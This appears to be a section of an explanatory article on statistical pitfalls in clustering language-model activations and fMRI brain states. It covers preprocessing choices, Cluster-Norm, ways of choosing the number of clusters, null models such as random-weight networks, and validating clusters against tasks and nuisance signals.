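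The analyst must also choose which token's activation to use. In the usual kind of language model, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is a popular choice. An experiment by Laurito and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. Each prompt contained a film review, then an answer ("positive" or "negative"), then an unrelated word such as "banana" or "shed". They recorded the activation at the unrelated word, which was the last token. The activation at the answer could not have contained any trace of that word, because the answer came first. They added this distraction deliberately, but a template that ends with varying punctuation could introduce one by accident.

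Averaging over all tokens (pooling) avoids relying on a single position, but it makes the result depend on prompt length. If a concept adds 5 to the activation of one token, it adds 0.5 to the average of a 10-token prompt and 0.1 to the average of a 50-token prompt.

It is usually better to drop the first token before clustering, because in many models its activation has a far larger norm than any other token's, whatever the word is. If first tokens stay in the data, k-means may give them a cluster of their own. If the analyst instead averages the activations in each prompt, the first token dominates the averages of short prompts more than those of long ones, and the clusters may follow prompt length.

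Many analysts then use principal component analysis to reduce thousands of dimensions to the few directions in which the data vary most. Suppose format is coded 0 or 5 along one axis and the concept 0 or 1 along another, with each value equally common and the two unrelated. Their variances are 6.25 and 0.25, so the concept accounts for less than 4% of the total. Keeping only the top component would remove the concept before clustering starts. Scaling every axis to the same variance would protect the concept but also magnify axes that contain only noise.

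A paper that says only that its authors "clustered the activations" leaves out choices that may have decided the result.

### Centring each prompt set separately

Analysts often combine prompts from several sources and subtract each source's average activation from the activations of its prompts to remove differences between sources. This works well if the concept is equally common in each source. Otherwise, the averages contain different amounts of the concept, and subtracting them shifts prompts that share the concept by different amounts.

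Suppose one axis codes a concept as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. If the concept appears in 80% of the prompts in set A and 20% of those in set B, the sets' averages along that axis are 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets, before centring | 1 | 0 |
| Set A, after centring | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Set B, after centring | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Two prompts that both contain the concept are now 0.6 apart if they come from different sets, which is the difference in how common the concept was in each set (0.8 − 0.2). The step was meant to remove differences between the sets, but it has created one along the concept's axis, and an analyst can't remove that difference without also removing the concept.

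A cut at zero would still sort these prompts perfectly, but with much less room for error. If the sets are the same size, 80% of all the prompts are now at 0.2 or −0.2, which are 0.4 apart instead of the original 1. With random scatter that has a standard deviation of 0.3, centring raises the error rate from cutting at the midpoint from about 5% to about 20%. If set A always had the concept and set B never did, centring would erase the difference between them completely.

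Dividing each set by its own standard deviation can distort the data further. If the activation is 1 for prompts with the concept and 0 for the others, a set with the concept in half its prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5, so scaling puts the two groups 2 apart. In a set where 95% of prompts have the concept, the standard deviation is 0.22, so scaling puts the groups 4.6 apart.

Centring all the prompts together leaves the concept intact, but it also leaves every difference between the sources, and the clusters may follow those differences. The best solution is to balance the prompts so that half of those from each source contain the concept, then centre each source separately. Both averages are then 0.5, so after centring the concept has a value of 0.5 where it is present and −0.5 where it is absent, whatever the source. This requires labels for at least a sample of the prompts. Without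 labels, the analyst can centre the data both ways, together and by source, and check whether the same clusters appear.

The separately cleaned blocks in the finger-tapping study were an all-or-nothing case of this kind. Centring alone couldn't have erased the difference between tapping and rest, because the study defined its states by covariance, which centring doesn't change. K-means assigns activations to clusters by their distance from each cluster's mean, so centring groups of activations separately could erase the differences between them.

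### Removing vector length

Some activations are much longer than others, and an analyst who cares only about their direction can divide each one by its length. Li and colleagues instead used regression to remove length in their study of attention heads. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head adds a vector to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. In an approach they call transformer connectomics, Li and colleagues measured a head's activity at each token by the length of the vector it added, and correlated the activity of every pair of heads across tokens.

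All the heads read from the residual stream, so a token that gives the stream a large norm may raise the activity of many heads at once, much as a deep breath raises the signal across the brain. Li and colleagues therefore regressed this norm out of each head's activity, a step they compare to global signal regression. They also set negative correlations to zero, because this kind of regression can create them.

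The regression didn't remove everything the heads have in common. Heads in the same layer remained strongly correlated. This may be because the formula appears to use the length of the stream at the bottom of the network, which would miss anything later layers add.

They then sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B into communities, sets of heads whose activity rises and falls together. The model has a known structure to check these communities against. Its 32 heads per layer come in groups of four that share the same key and value weights, which help determine what information a head finds and passes on. Within a layer, correlation strength averaged 0.36 between heads in the same group and 0.18 between heads in different groups.

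The communities partly matched these groups. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell in the same community, compared with 68.5% when Li and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer. The difference is modest, equivalent to 3.2 heads out of four instead of 2.7. But it is about 16 times the standard deviation of the shuffled results, so it isn't due to chance.

This is good evidence that the method can detect real structure, but the structure is part of the model's architecture, which its designers fixed before training, and not a concept. Even after cleaning the data for length, an analyst who didn't know about the shared weights might have looked at which texts activate a community and named it after their topic.

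A second test gives scores with and without the regression. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that together predict which person's name comes next in a sentence, and had sorted them into seven roles. Li and colleagues scored how well their communities matched these roles, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.41 without the regression and 0.37 with it. The difference means little with only 26 heads, but there is no sign that removing length made the known structure easier to see.

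### Treating the clusters as the nuisance

Cluster-Norm, a 2024 method by Laurito and colleagues, treats clusters in the activations as distractions and removes them before searching for the concept. Most people who cluster activations hope instead that the clusters represent the concept.

The method uses contrast pairs, each made of one prompt with two opposite endings. For example, a film review might be followed by a statement that its sentiment is "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. The aim is to find the direction that separates true endings from false ones without using labels.

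1. Record the model's activation for both versions of each prompt.
2. Average the two activations in each pair. Truth should cancel out, because every pair has one true and one false ending. Anything the two versions share, such as an unrelated word, remains.
3. Cluster the averages. Laurito's team used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
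4. Within each cluster, centre and scale the activations for the "positive" endings, then do the same separately for the "negative" endings.
5. Subtract one version from the other in each pair, and search these differences for the concept.

Subtracting one version from the other may not remove an unrelated word that appears in both, because a model can also represent combinations, such as "banana" following "positive". Suppose the difference between versions is 3 along one axis for every "banana" pair and 1 for every "shed" pair, while truth contributes 0.5 or −0.5 along another axis. Centring the whole dataset subtracts 2 and leaves 1 and −1, so the word is still the largest difference. Centring the "banana" and "shed" pairs separately leaves zero on the first axis, so truth becomes the largest difference.

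Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with two search methods. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two endings probabilities that add up to one. The other method takes the direction in which the differences vary most. One test added unrelated words, and another added the randomly chosen opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5.

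| Distraction | Search method | Whole dataset centred | Cluster-Norm | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Unrelated word | Largest variation | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Largest variation | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Three of the four improvements are large. The researchers tested the directions on new prompts without applying Cluster-Norm to them, so directions found with Cluster-Norm also work on data that hasn't been cleaned this way. Cluster-Norm made almost no difference on Mistral-7B in a third experiment, which varied the instructions and added no distraction. It made results worse on one of the five other models, Phi-2, in the test with Alice's opinion.

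Cluster-Norm depends on the pair averages containing no information about which ending is true. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this condition and say it seems to hold in practice. It may not hold for film reviews, because both versions of a pair contain the same review. Their average could easily reflect whether the review is favourable, which determines which ending is true. If a cluster contained only favourable reviews, "positive" would be the true ending in every pair. Centring the "positive" and "negative" endings separately would then remove the difference between true and false. A cluster in which 80% of the reviews are favourable would behave like set A in the earlier example.

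The accuracies of 0.77 and 0.81 show that this didn't happen completely, but it may have happened in part, which could explain some of the gap to 0.94. Small clusters are especially risky. The researchers allowed clusters as small as five pairs, and five random pairs from a balanced dataset will all have the same true ending one time in 16. An analyst can check by labelling a sample of pairs from each cluster and counting how often "positive" is the true ending. If the share is far from half, the cleaning is removing part of the concept.

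## Deciding whether there are distinct states, and how many

A clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the data contain any, so an analyst needs separate evidence that distinct states exist. fMRI researchers have argued about this for more than a decade, mostly about one method.

### The sliding-window recipe

*Tracking Whole-Brain Connectivity Dynamics in the Resting State* (Allen, Damaraju and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to resting scans of 405 young adults, and many later studies copied it. A typical example, *Abnormal Brain Functional Network Dynamics in Acute CO Poisoning*, used scans of 200 images taken two seconds apart.

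1. Reduce each scan to a set of components.
2. Take a window of 22 images (44 seconds) and estimate the connectivity between every pair of components. This gives one matrix.
3. Move the window along by one image and repeat, which gives 178 matrices per scan.
4. Pool the matrices from everyone and run k-means on them, many times from different starting points.
5. Choose k with the elbow rule, explained below. Here it gave four states.

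Researchers then report how long people stay in each state and how often they switch. The same method gave three states in *Acupuncture Alters Brain's Dynamic Functional Network Connectivity in Stroke Patients*. *Functional connectivity dynamics slow with descent from wakefulness to sleep* used seven states, following Allen and colleagues.

The 178 matrices contain much less information than their number suggests, because each window shares 21 of its 22 images with the next and only nine windows fit in the scan without overlapping. Even if the signals were pure noise, with each image independent of the last, estimates from neighbouring windows would correlate at about 0.95. The matrices therefore change slowly, and k-means puts long runs of them in the same cluster, so a long stay in one state is partly a result of the overlap. Averaging a language model's activations over a sliding window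 of tokens has the same effect.

### How k-means divides a smooth cloud

To use the elbow rule, an analyst runs k-means for several values of k and measures how far the data lie from their cluster centres. This distance falls as k rises, because each point tends to be nearer to a centre when there are more of them. The analyst picks the k at which the fall slows sharply, where a graph of distance against k bends like an elbow.

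However, data without clusters can also produce a bend. The table shows how much of the total squared distance remains for three sets of points along a line.

| Number of clusters (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly | 100% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Points in one bell curve | 100% | 36% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Two tight groups, ten standard deviations apart | 100% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

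Only the data in the last row contain groups, but many people would see an elbow at two or three in the first two rows. The clusters would also look different, because with k = 2, k-means cuts the bell curve down the middle and places the centres 1.6 standard deviations apart. If the points were connectivity matrices, the two centres would make two distinct-looking pictures of the brain. A statistical test comparing the clusters would give a tiny p-value, because k-means splits the points in a way that makes the clusters differ.

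Real data have many dimensions, which makes the bend harder to see. Splitting a perfectly round ten-dimensional cloud into two clusters reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by only about 6%. But fMRI data and activations usually vary much more in some directions than others, and k-means tends to split them along the direction in which they vary most.

The last row differs from the others in having a gap, which the elbow rule doesn't check for. Almost no points lie halfway between its two groups, whereas the bell curve is most crowded in the middle.

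### Sampling error

If a brain's connectivity never changed, you'd expect its connectivity matrices to form a smooth cloud. Laumann and colleagues argue that most apparent change in resting connectivity is sampling error, the chance variation from estimating a correlation with too little data. The BOLD signal is slow, so even a minute of scanning contains few independent measurements. With 12 independent measurements per window, the estimated correlation between two regions whose true correlation is zero will fall between about −0.57 and 0.57 in 95% of windows.

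Laumann and colleagues simulated pairs of signals with a fixed correlation and the same mix of frequencies as real BOLD data. They ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation and measured how the spread of the estimates depended on the length of the recording. With less than two minutes of data, the 95% range of estimates for a true correlation of 0.1 overlapped the range for 0.7. Separating 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes of data. In the 204 articles they surveyed, the median amount of data was 8 minutes per person for the whole scan, and each window is much shorter.

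Requiring the two ranges not to overlap is strict, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their ranges overlap a little. The simulation also covers only one pair of regions, while k-means uses many pairs at once and averages thousands of windows to find each centre. Laumann and colleagues acknowledge that pooling can help, but even then they have found it hard to measure change reliably. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against trusting the state assigned to an individual window, but weaker evidence against the cluster centres.

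Measuring how much a correlation changes over time is harder than measuring the correlation itself. A correlation averages products of two signal values, but its variance involves products of four, which chance affects more. In studies that scanned people twice, sliding-window measures usually had a reliability below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Comparing a scan with data that have no states

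Even constant connectivity produces variation between windows, so researchers need to know how much to expect. They can estimate this with a null model, here artificial data that resemble the scan but contain no changes of state. Laumann and colleagues recommend matching the real scan's overall correlations, its mix of frequencies, and how strongly each moment depends on earlier ones. The frequencies matter because slow signals provide fewer independent measurements per window. If the artificial signals were faster than the real ones, their windows would vary less by chance, and the real scan would look dynamic by comparison.

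One way to make such data is to break each region's signal into waves of different frequencies, shift each wave in time by a random amount, and add the waves back together. The shift at each frequency must be the same for every region, to preserve the correlations between regions. The analyst then runs the whole recipe, including k-means, on the artificial scan and compares the results with those from the real scan.

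According to Laumann and colleagues, real resting scans usually differ only slightly from such null models, but the largest study covered here did find a difference. In *Replicability of time-varying connectivity patterns in large resting state fMRI samples*, Abrol, Damaraju and colleagues (2017) divided 7,000 of their 7,500 scans into 28 groups of 250 people and ran the recipe separately in each group, using five minutes of data per person. Similar states appeared in all the groups, and some measures of how the states behaved differed significantly from those in artificial data with constant connectivity.

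Beating the null model is better evidence for states than replicating the cluster centres. If you draw two large samples from the same smooth, elongated cloud, k-means will cut both in about the same place, so the centres will replicate even though there are no groups. Beating the null model rules out this explanation, at least for the kind of cloud the null model describes. It doesn't show why the data differ from the null model, and the cause could be a burst of head movement.

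### The case that the changes are real

Tagliazucchi (2024), in *Rest assured*, accepts that sliding windows can give a false impression of change, but argues that other evidence shows the changes are real and come from neurons. In people, fMRI connectivity rises and falls with electrical activity recorded from the scalp at the same time. In anaesthetised monkeys, it follows slow electrical activity recorded inside the brain. Neither head movement nor sampling error in fMRI would easily explain this, because the electrical recordings don't depend on the BOLD signal.

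Some of the states probably reflect sleepiness. *On wakefulness fluctuations as a source of BOLD functional connectivity dynamics* clustered connectivity over time and found states that matched wakefulness and sleep, as measured by EEG, in healthy people and people with narcolepsy. The EEG is independent evidence that these states reflect a real change in the brain. Sleepiness may be common in resting scans, since about a third of people who lie in the scanner with their eyes closed enter light sleep within three minutes, according to research that Laumann and colleagues cite. Only 8% of the studies they surveyed monitored alertness.

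The two sides partly agree, since Laumann and colleagues also accept that connectivity changes with alertness and with tasks, usually over minutes. Tagliazucchi thinks the faster changes are real too, but attributes them mainly to the brain's inherent instability, because much of the organisation of resting activity persists under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. Although Tagliazucchi defends dynamic connectivity, this explanation gives little support for naming resting states after thoughts.

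### When a model gives each person one state

Hidden Markov models avoid sliding windows, and Tagliazucchi argues that they have overcome the problems with them. But these models are prone to model stasis, the collapse to one state per person mentioned earlier. Ahrends and colleagues investigated the causes of this collapse in *Data and model considerations for estimating time-varying functional connectivity in fMRI*.

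They measured stasis by maximum fractional occupancy, the share of a person's scan taken up by the state they spend the most time in. If someone spends 70% of the scan in state 1, 20% in state 2 and 10% in state 3, their maximum fractional occupancy is 70%. The average across people is 100% when each person stays in one state, and about 1/K when everyone uses all K states equally.

Ahrends and colleagues first simulated data that contained states. Each simulated person's signal was an equal mixture of two parts. One had a fixed connectivity pattern specific to that person, while the other switched among states that everyone shared. The researchers varied how much people differed from one another and how much the states differed, using ten levels of each, and fitted a six-state hidden Markov model to all 100 combinations.

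When people differed a lot and the states differed little, the model assigned each person a single state, a result called stasis. The data still contained switching, but the model's six states captured the larger differences between people instead. Stasis became more common when the researchers simulated fewer people or more brain regions.

They then used real resting scans from 200 people, each about 14 and a half minutes long, and usually fitted 12 states. If each person had spent equal time in every state, the maximum fractional occupancy would have been about 8%. It averaged between 36% and 55%, depending on how they divided the brain into regions. More data reduced stasis, but the strongest predictor of stasis was the number of values the model had to estimate for each state. A state's covariance matrix contains 1,275 separate values with 50 regions and 5,050 with 100.

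Differences between people mattered much less than in the simulation. The ways of dividing the brain that made people look most alike produced the most stasis, the opposite of what Ahrends and colleagues had expected. Their simulation used only one division, so it couldn't have shown this.

High occupancy in a real scan is hard to interpret by itself, because one state is the correct answer if the person's connectivity didn't change. Low occupancy doesn't prove that the states are real, since Ahrends and colleagues could often reduce occupancy just by fitting more states.

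### One state per problem

The same failure can easily happen with a language model. Suppose an analyst fits a hidden Markov model to a language model's sentence-by-sentence activations on 100 maths problems, hoping to find stages of reasoning that recur across problems. A geometry problem differs from an algebra problem in every sentence, and those differences may well be larger than the differences between stages. The hidden Markov model could then use one state for geometry and another for algebra. If the problems came from several datasets, it could use one state per dataset.

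An analyst can also easily try to estimate too many values from too little data. A covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate values per state. Reducing the activations to 50 components lowers this to 1,275. But 100 problems of 40 sentences each provide only 4,000 sentences, so a model with eight states would estimate each state's 1,275 values from an average of 500 sentences. Using fewer components, or a simpler description of each state, would make stasis less likely.

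The analyst can calculate the maximum fractional occupancy for each problem, as Ahrends and colleagues did for each person, but short texts need a different benchmark. If you assign five sentences at random to four equally common states, the most common state in the text will take up 50% of it on average, not 25%. A fair benchmark comes from randomly assigning the same number of sentences as the text contains.

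One possible remedy is to subtract each problem's average activation before clustering. *Functional connectivity dynamics slow with descent from wakefulness to sleep* similarly subtracted each person's average connectivity. Its cluster centres looked markedly different from those of Allen and colleagues, which it attributed to the subtraction. For activations, this step has the drawback described earlier for centring prompt sets separately, because some problems involve more calculation and others more checking.

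### Letting the data choose the number of states

An analyst can avoid choosing k by using a model that infers the number of groups from the data, as Nielsen and colleagues did with the infinite hidden Markov model. For data without a time order, the best-known such model is the Dirichlet process mixture, which weights its groups by the same stick-breaking procedure. Researchers often fit one and report the number of groups it used as an estimate of how many exist.

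Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that this estimate can stay wrong however much data you collect. Even when the data come from a fixed number of groups, the model doesn't become certain of the right number. The result covers Dirichlet process and Pitman-Yor process mixtures, for groups with many kinds of distribution, including multidimensional Gaussians.

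A case with one true group and 1,000 observations shows why. With γ, which controls the stick-breaking, set to 1, the model assigns almost equal probability to two descriptions before seeing the data. The first is that all 1,000 observations belong together, and the second is that 999 belong together and one, which could be any of them, has a group to itself. The data make the second description less likely, but only by a roughly constant factor, because only one observation is out of place. The same is true with a million observations, so the probability of an extra group does not fall to zero as the data grow.

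*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to other models. But *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the model can find the right number if it also estimates γ from the data. These theorems are about mixtures, so they don't directly apply to the infinite hidden Markov model, where the order of the observations matters. An analyst can reduce the error in the number of groups by ignoring those that contain only a handful of observations.

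A more serious difficulty for activations is that the groups may not have the shape that the model assumes. This also affects the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular way to choose the number of groups. It gives each model the score

BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where p is the number of values the model estimates, n is the number of observations, and L is how probable the fitted model makes the data. The analyst chooses the number of groups with the lowest score, so an extra group has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra values.

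Two overlapping bell-shaped groups will fit a single, slightly lopsided group in ten dimensions a little better than one will. If they raise the log probability, ln(L), by 0.02 per observation, the better fit lowers the BIC by 0.04 × n. The second group also adds 66 values (10 for its centre, 55 for its covariance matrix and one for its size), which raise the BIC by 66 × ln(n). With 1,000 observations, the decrease is 40 and the increase is 456, so minimising the BIC gives one group. With 100,000, the decrease is 4,000 and the increase is 760, so it gives at least two. The result changes at about 16,000 observations.

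The BIC correctly selects two bell curves here because they describe the data better than one, but it would be a mistake to treat each curve as a separate state. Activations are rarely bell-shaped, and it is easy to collect a million of them, so this mistake is a likely reason for counting too many states.

### How many clusters are in the "artificial hivemind"?

A recent dispute about language models shows how much the methods can disagree. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. This was their leading example of an "artificial hivemind", in which different models produce much the same ideas.

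In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested the claim with 2,150 answers that the original researchers had collected from 43 models, and 750 new answers from 15 more recent ones. They clustered embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent a text, rather than activations from the model that wrote it. The problem of counting clusters is the same for both.

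Three methods estimated the number of clusters. The first fitted mixtures of round clusters on a sphere and chose the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The second, HDBSCAN, identified clusters as dense regions. The third, the eigengap method, built a network linking similar answers and estimated how many parts of it were only loosely connected to each other.

| Answers | BIC | HDBSCAN | Eigengap |
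|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,150 original answers | 42 | 5 | 4 |
| Random samples of 15 of the original models (750 answers) | 16–18 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| The 750 new answers | 31 | 11 | 14 |

The methods gave from 4 to 42 clusters on the same 2,150 answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues used about a third of the answers, the number of clusters selected using BIC fell by more than half, as you'd expect if BIC was splitting irregular groups. They acknowledge that BIC can produce too many clusters when the data have many dimensions.

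The number of clusters HDBSCAN found depended on the smallest group it was set to count as a cluster. Across 12 topics in the new data, the median number of clusters fell from 32.5 to 4 as this minimum rose from 5 answers to 50. With a minimum of 50, HDBSCAN found two clusters in the original answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that the methods usually find more than two clusters. That is a fair objection to the original description, but it isn't much evidence for any other number, especially since BIC can find several clusters in a single irregular cloud. They also ran a more useful test without clustering, in which a language model read each answer and recorded what it compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, which wasn't the second most common comparison. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many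 rare ones, and no number of clusters describes that very well.

An analyst can run a similar check on activations by reading a random sample of texts from each cluster and from the boundaries between clusters. If the texts at a boundary blend gradually from one side to the other, the boundary is probably arbitrary.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon that appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If you test 1,000 voxels that contain only noise, about 50 will pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

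*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who study neural networks have the same problem, and that correcting for multiple tests will only solve the easy cases. Many methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, because their weights are random. The paper proposes running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + the number of random networks).

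Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048, if the real network beats them all.

The researchers trained a probe at each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes at every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, although the later layers came closer. When the researchers tested the probes on parts of speech instead, only those at the middle layers beat the random copies.

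Unlike the dead salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, a random network's activations do carry information about the prompt. Different words enter the network as different vectors, and random layers scramble this information without destroying it. A probe can still learn that the pattern left by "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews. BERT's activations may therefore still contain information about sentiment, but this test couldn't distinguish what BERT had learned from what was already available in the words.

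A third experiment, which gave a clearer result, used the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers randomised only the layers and kept the learned word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word vectors contained.

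Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Like clustering, it works without labels, and the patterns are named afterwards, often automatically. One language model reads texts where a pattern is active and writes an explanation, then a model uses that explanation to predict where else the pattern will be active. The explanation gets a higher score when the predictions are more accurate.

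Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. In many cases, especially with the larger models, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests the explanations depended on each word having a consistent vector, which it has even in an untrained network.

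Trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens activated each pattern. In trained models, patterns in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you'd expect from more abstract concepts. In random networks, patterns mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. Someone who clusters activations could make the same comparison by checking whether a cluster contains many different words or repeats the same few.

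### Null models for activations

Random weights are only one of the null models that an analyst can use, and each one tests a different explanation of the clusters.

| Null model | What it preserves | What the real data rule out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The prompts and the network's design | The prompts' wording and the design alone produce the clusters |
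| Bell-shaped (Gaussian) data with the same average and covariance | The overall position and shape of the cloud | K-means is cutting up one smooth, bell-shaped cloud |
| The same activations in shuffled order | Every activation | Runs of the same state are due to chance |

The analyst has to repeat every step on the null data, including the choice of k, and compare the two results using a statistic chosen in advance. One option is to split the data into two clusters and calculate the total squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre, as a percentage of the total squared distance to the overall mean. If this is 34% for the real activations and 36% for the Gaussian data, there is little reason to believe in two groups. If it is 4% for the real activations, they probably have structure that the Gaussian data lacks.

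A random network's weights should be about the same size as the trained network's. Heap and colleagues found that networks randomised in this way behaved more like the trained model than Pythia's own starting weights did. An analyst who used the starting weights might therefore find a difference caused by the size of the weights rather than by concepts. Clusters that also appear in the random network can still be real, but the analyst shouldn't present them as learned.

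Activations often differ from the Gaussian null for reasons unrelated to distinct clusters. A few extreme values are enough, such as first-token activations with very large norms. A direct check for a gap is therefore useful. The analyst can project the activations onto the line between two cluster centres and see whether few of them fall near the middle. They should use new prompts for this, because k-means can create an apparent gap in the data it was fitted to, particularly when there are many dimensions and few prompts.

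If the prompts come from several datasets, the analyst can also generate a separate Gaussian cloud for each dataset, with the same average and covariance as that dataset's activations. These artificial data will form clusters by dataset. The analyst has reason to look for another explanation only if the real activations show more structure than the artificial data.

Shuffling the order has no effect on k-means, but it is useful for testing a hidden Markov model. The analyst should shuffle within each text. Shuffling across texts would mix up their topics, and a model with one state per text would then beat the null easily. Even within a text, neighbouring activations resemble each other because they share a topic and much of the same context, so a gradual drift can beat the shuffled data without any switching between states. The method of shifting waves in time, borrowed from fMRI, gives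 a harder test because it preserves gradual drift. (Shuffling the sentences and running the model again is a different control, since it changes the activations as well as their order.)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, which takes very little compute. This works for claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them together. It doesn't work for k-means with Euclidean distance, because rotation leaves the distance between every pair of points unchanged, so the null data would have the same clusters as the real data.

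## Measuring what the states follow

To justify a name for clusters that beat the null models, an analyst still has to compare the clusters with labels that the algorithm never used, such as the task a person was performing or the format of a prompt. fMRI researchers have compared brain states with the tasks they assigned to participants, and with the heartbeats, breathing and head movements they recorded during scans.

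### States that matched known tasks

Nobody knows what a resting person is thinking about, so the states found in a resting scan can't be checked against known mental activity. In *Tracking ongoing cognition in individuals using brief, whole-brain functional connectivity patterns*, Gonzalez-Castillo, Hoy and colleagues (2015) scanned people continuously for about 25 minutes while they switched between four tasks on a schedule, which provided a record of what each person was supposed to be doing and when. The tasks were mental arithmetic, identifying marked fish in a video, a memory task (pressing a button when a shape matched the one shown two before it), and rest. Each task came up twice, for three minutes each time, with 12 seconds of instructions between blocks.

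The researchers used the usual method of windows and k-means, with four clusters for each person. They didn't give k-means the task schedule, but its clusters matched the tasks almost perfectly, even with windows as short as 22.5 seconds. The clusters matched much less accurately for the people who did worst at the tasks. You'd expect this if the clusters depend on what people actually did, since someone who daydreams during the arithmetic is partly resting.

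The design also rules out some common nuisance variables. The researchers clustered each person's windows separately, so differences between people could not produce the states. Slow drift in the scanner or in alertness would tend to put neighbouring blocks in the same cluster, but neighbouring blocks never shared a task. Eight blocks can be sorted into four pairs in 105 ways, so clusters that paired whole blocks at random would match the schedule about 1% of the time, or somewhat more often if they never paired neighbours.

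However, the researchers set k to four because they knew there were four tasks. Nielsen and colleagues raised this objection, and also pointed out that the researchers did not test the clusters on independent data. The missing test matters less than it would for a probe, because k-means never used the task labels. The choice of k matters more, because someone without the task schedule might have chosen three clusters, which would have merged two tasks, or seven, which would have split some. The study is good evidence that k-means divides one person's scan by task when k is four, but it doesn't show how many states a resting scan contains, or whether it contains any.

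Xie, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2018) studied the original 17 people and eight new ones in a follow-up, *Time-varying whole-brain functional network connectivity coupled to task engagement*. They again set k to four and cut each scan into 32 windows of 45 seconds, eight per task. No window spanned two tasks, which an analyst can only arrange by knowing the schedule. After excluding one person, they found that clusters and tasks agreed on 78.5% of windows on average. Agreement was 100% for one person who did well at the tasks and 53% for one who did badly.

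The 53% agreement is closer to chance than it looks. If we label each cluster with the task it matches best, random clusters will agree with the tasks on about 40% of 32 windows, not 25%.

The arithmetic cluster could reflect reading digits and pressing buttons as much as calculating. People doing the arithmetic read digits and pressed a button every five seconds, while people at rest looked at a still crosshair. Xie and colleagues filtered out fast changes in the signal partly to remove the rhythm of the button presses, but filtering cannot remove the effect of what people were looking at. Similarly, a cluster of a language model's activations might match maths problems because they contain digits.

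### States that matched breathing and head motion

An analyst can also start from the nuisance variables and see how much of the apparent switching they reproduce. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and Mitsis (2021) did this in *Physiological and motion signatures in static and time-varying functional connectivity*, using 1,568 resting scans, four from each of 392 people, who wore a finger pulse sensor and a breathing belt. This is the study mentioned earlier that compared 12 cleaning pipelines with artificial scans containing only nuisance.

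It covered four processes: head motion, chest movement during breathing, blood pulsing with each heartbeat, and slower changes in blood flow that follow changes in heart rate and breathing. For each brain region, the researchers used regression to estimate how much of the signal came from each process. They built an artificial scan for each process by keeping its contribution and replacing the rest of the signal with random noise. Without the noise, two regions that heart rate barely affects would appear perfectly correlated, because both signals would be multiples of the same heart-rate signal.

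Next they measured how similar the connectivity was between each pair of windows in the same scan, leaving out overlapping windows, which look alike because they share data. If windows 5 and 40 look alike both in the real scan and in the artificial scan that contains only head motion, head motion could be the reason the pattern came back.

The recurring patterns in the real scans resembled those produced by head motion and by the slow changes in blood flow, but not those produced by chest movement or the pulse. This is probably because chest movement and the pulse are regular enough to affect every window about equally. Chest movement did strengthen connections within each hemisphere when averaged over the whole scan, so a nuisance variable can distort average connectivity without creating any switching between states.

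Each process also had a typical pattern. The slow changes in blood flow strengthened connections across the whole brain, especially those of the visual regions. Head motion mainly affected connections within the visual regions, within the movement and touch regions, and within the default mode network, a set of regions most active at rest. Analysts should check any state with one of these patterns against the heart rate, breathing and motion records before labelling it as a thought.

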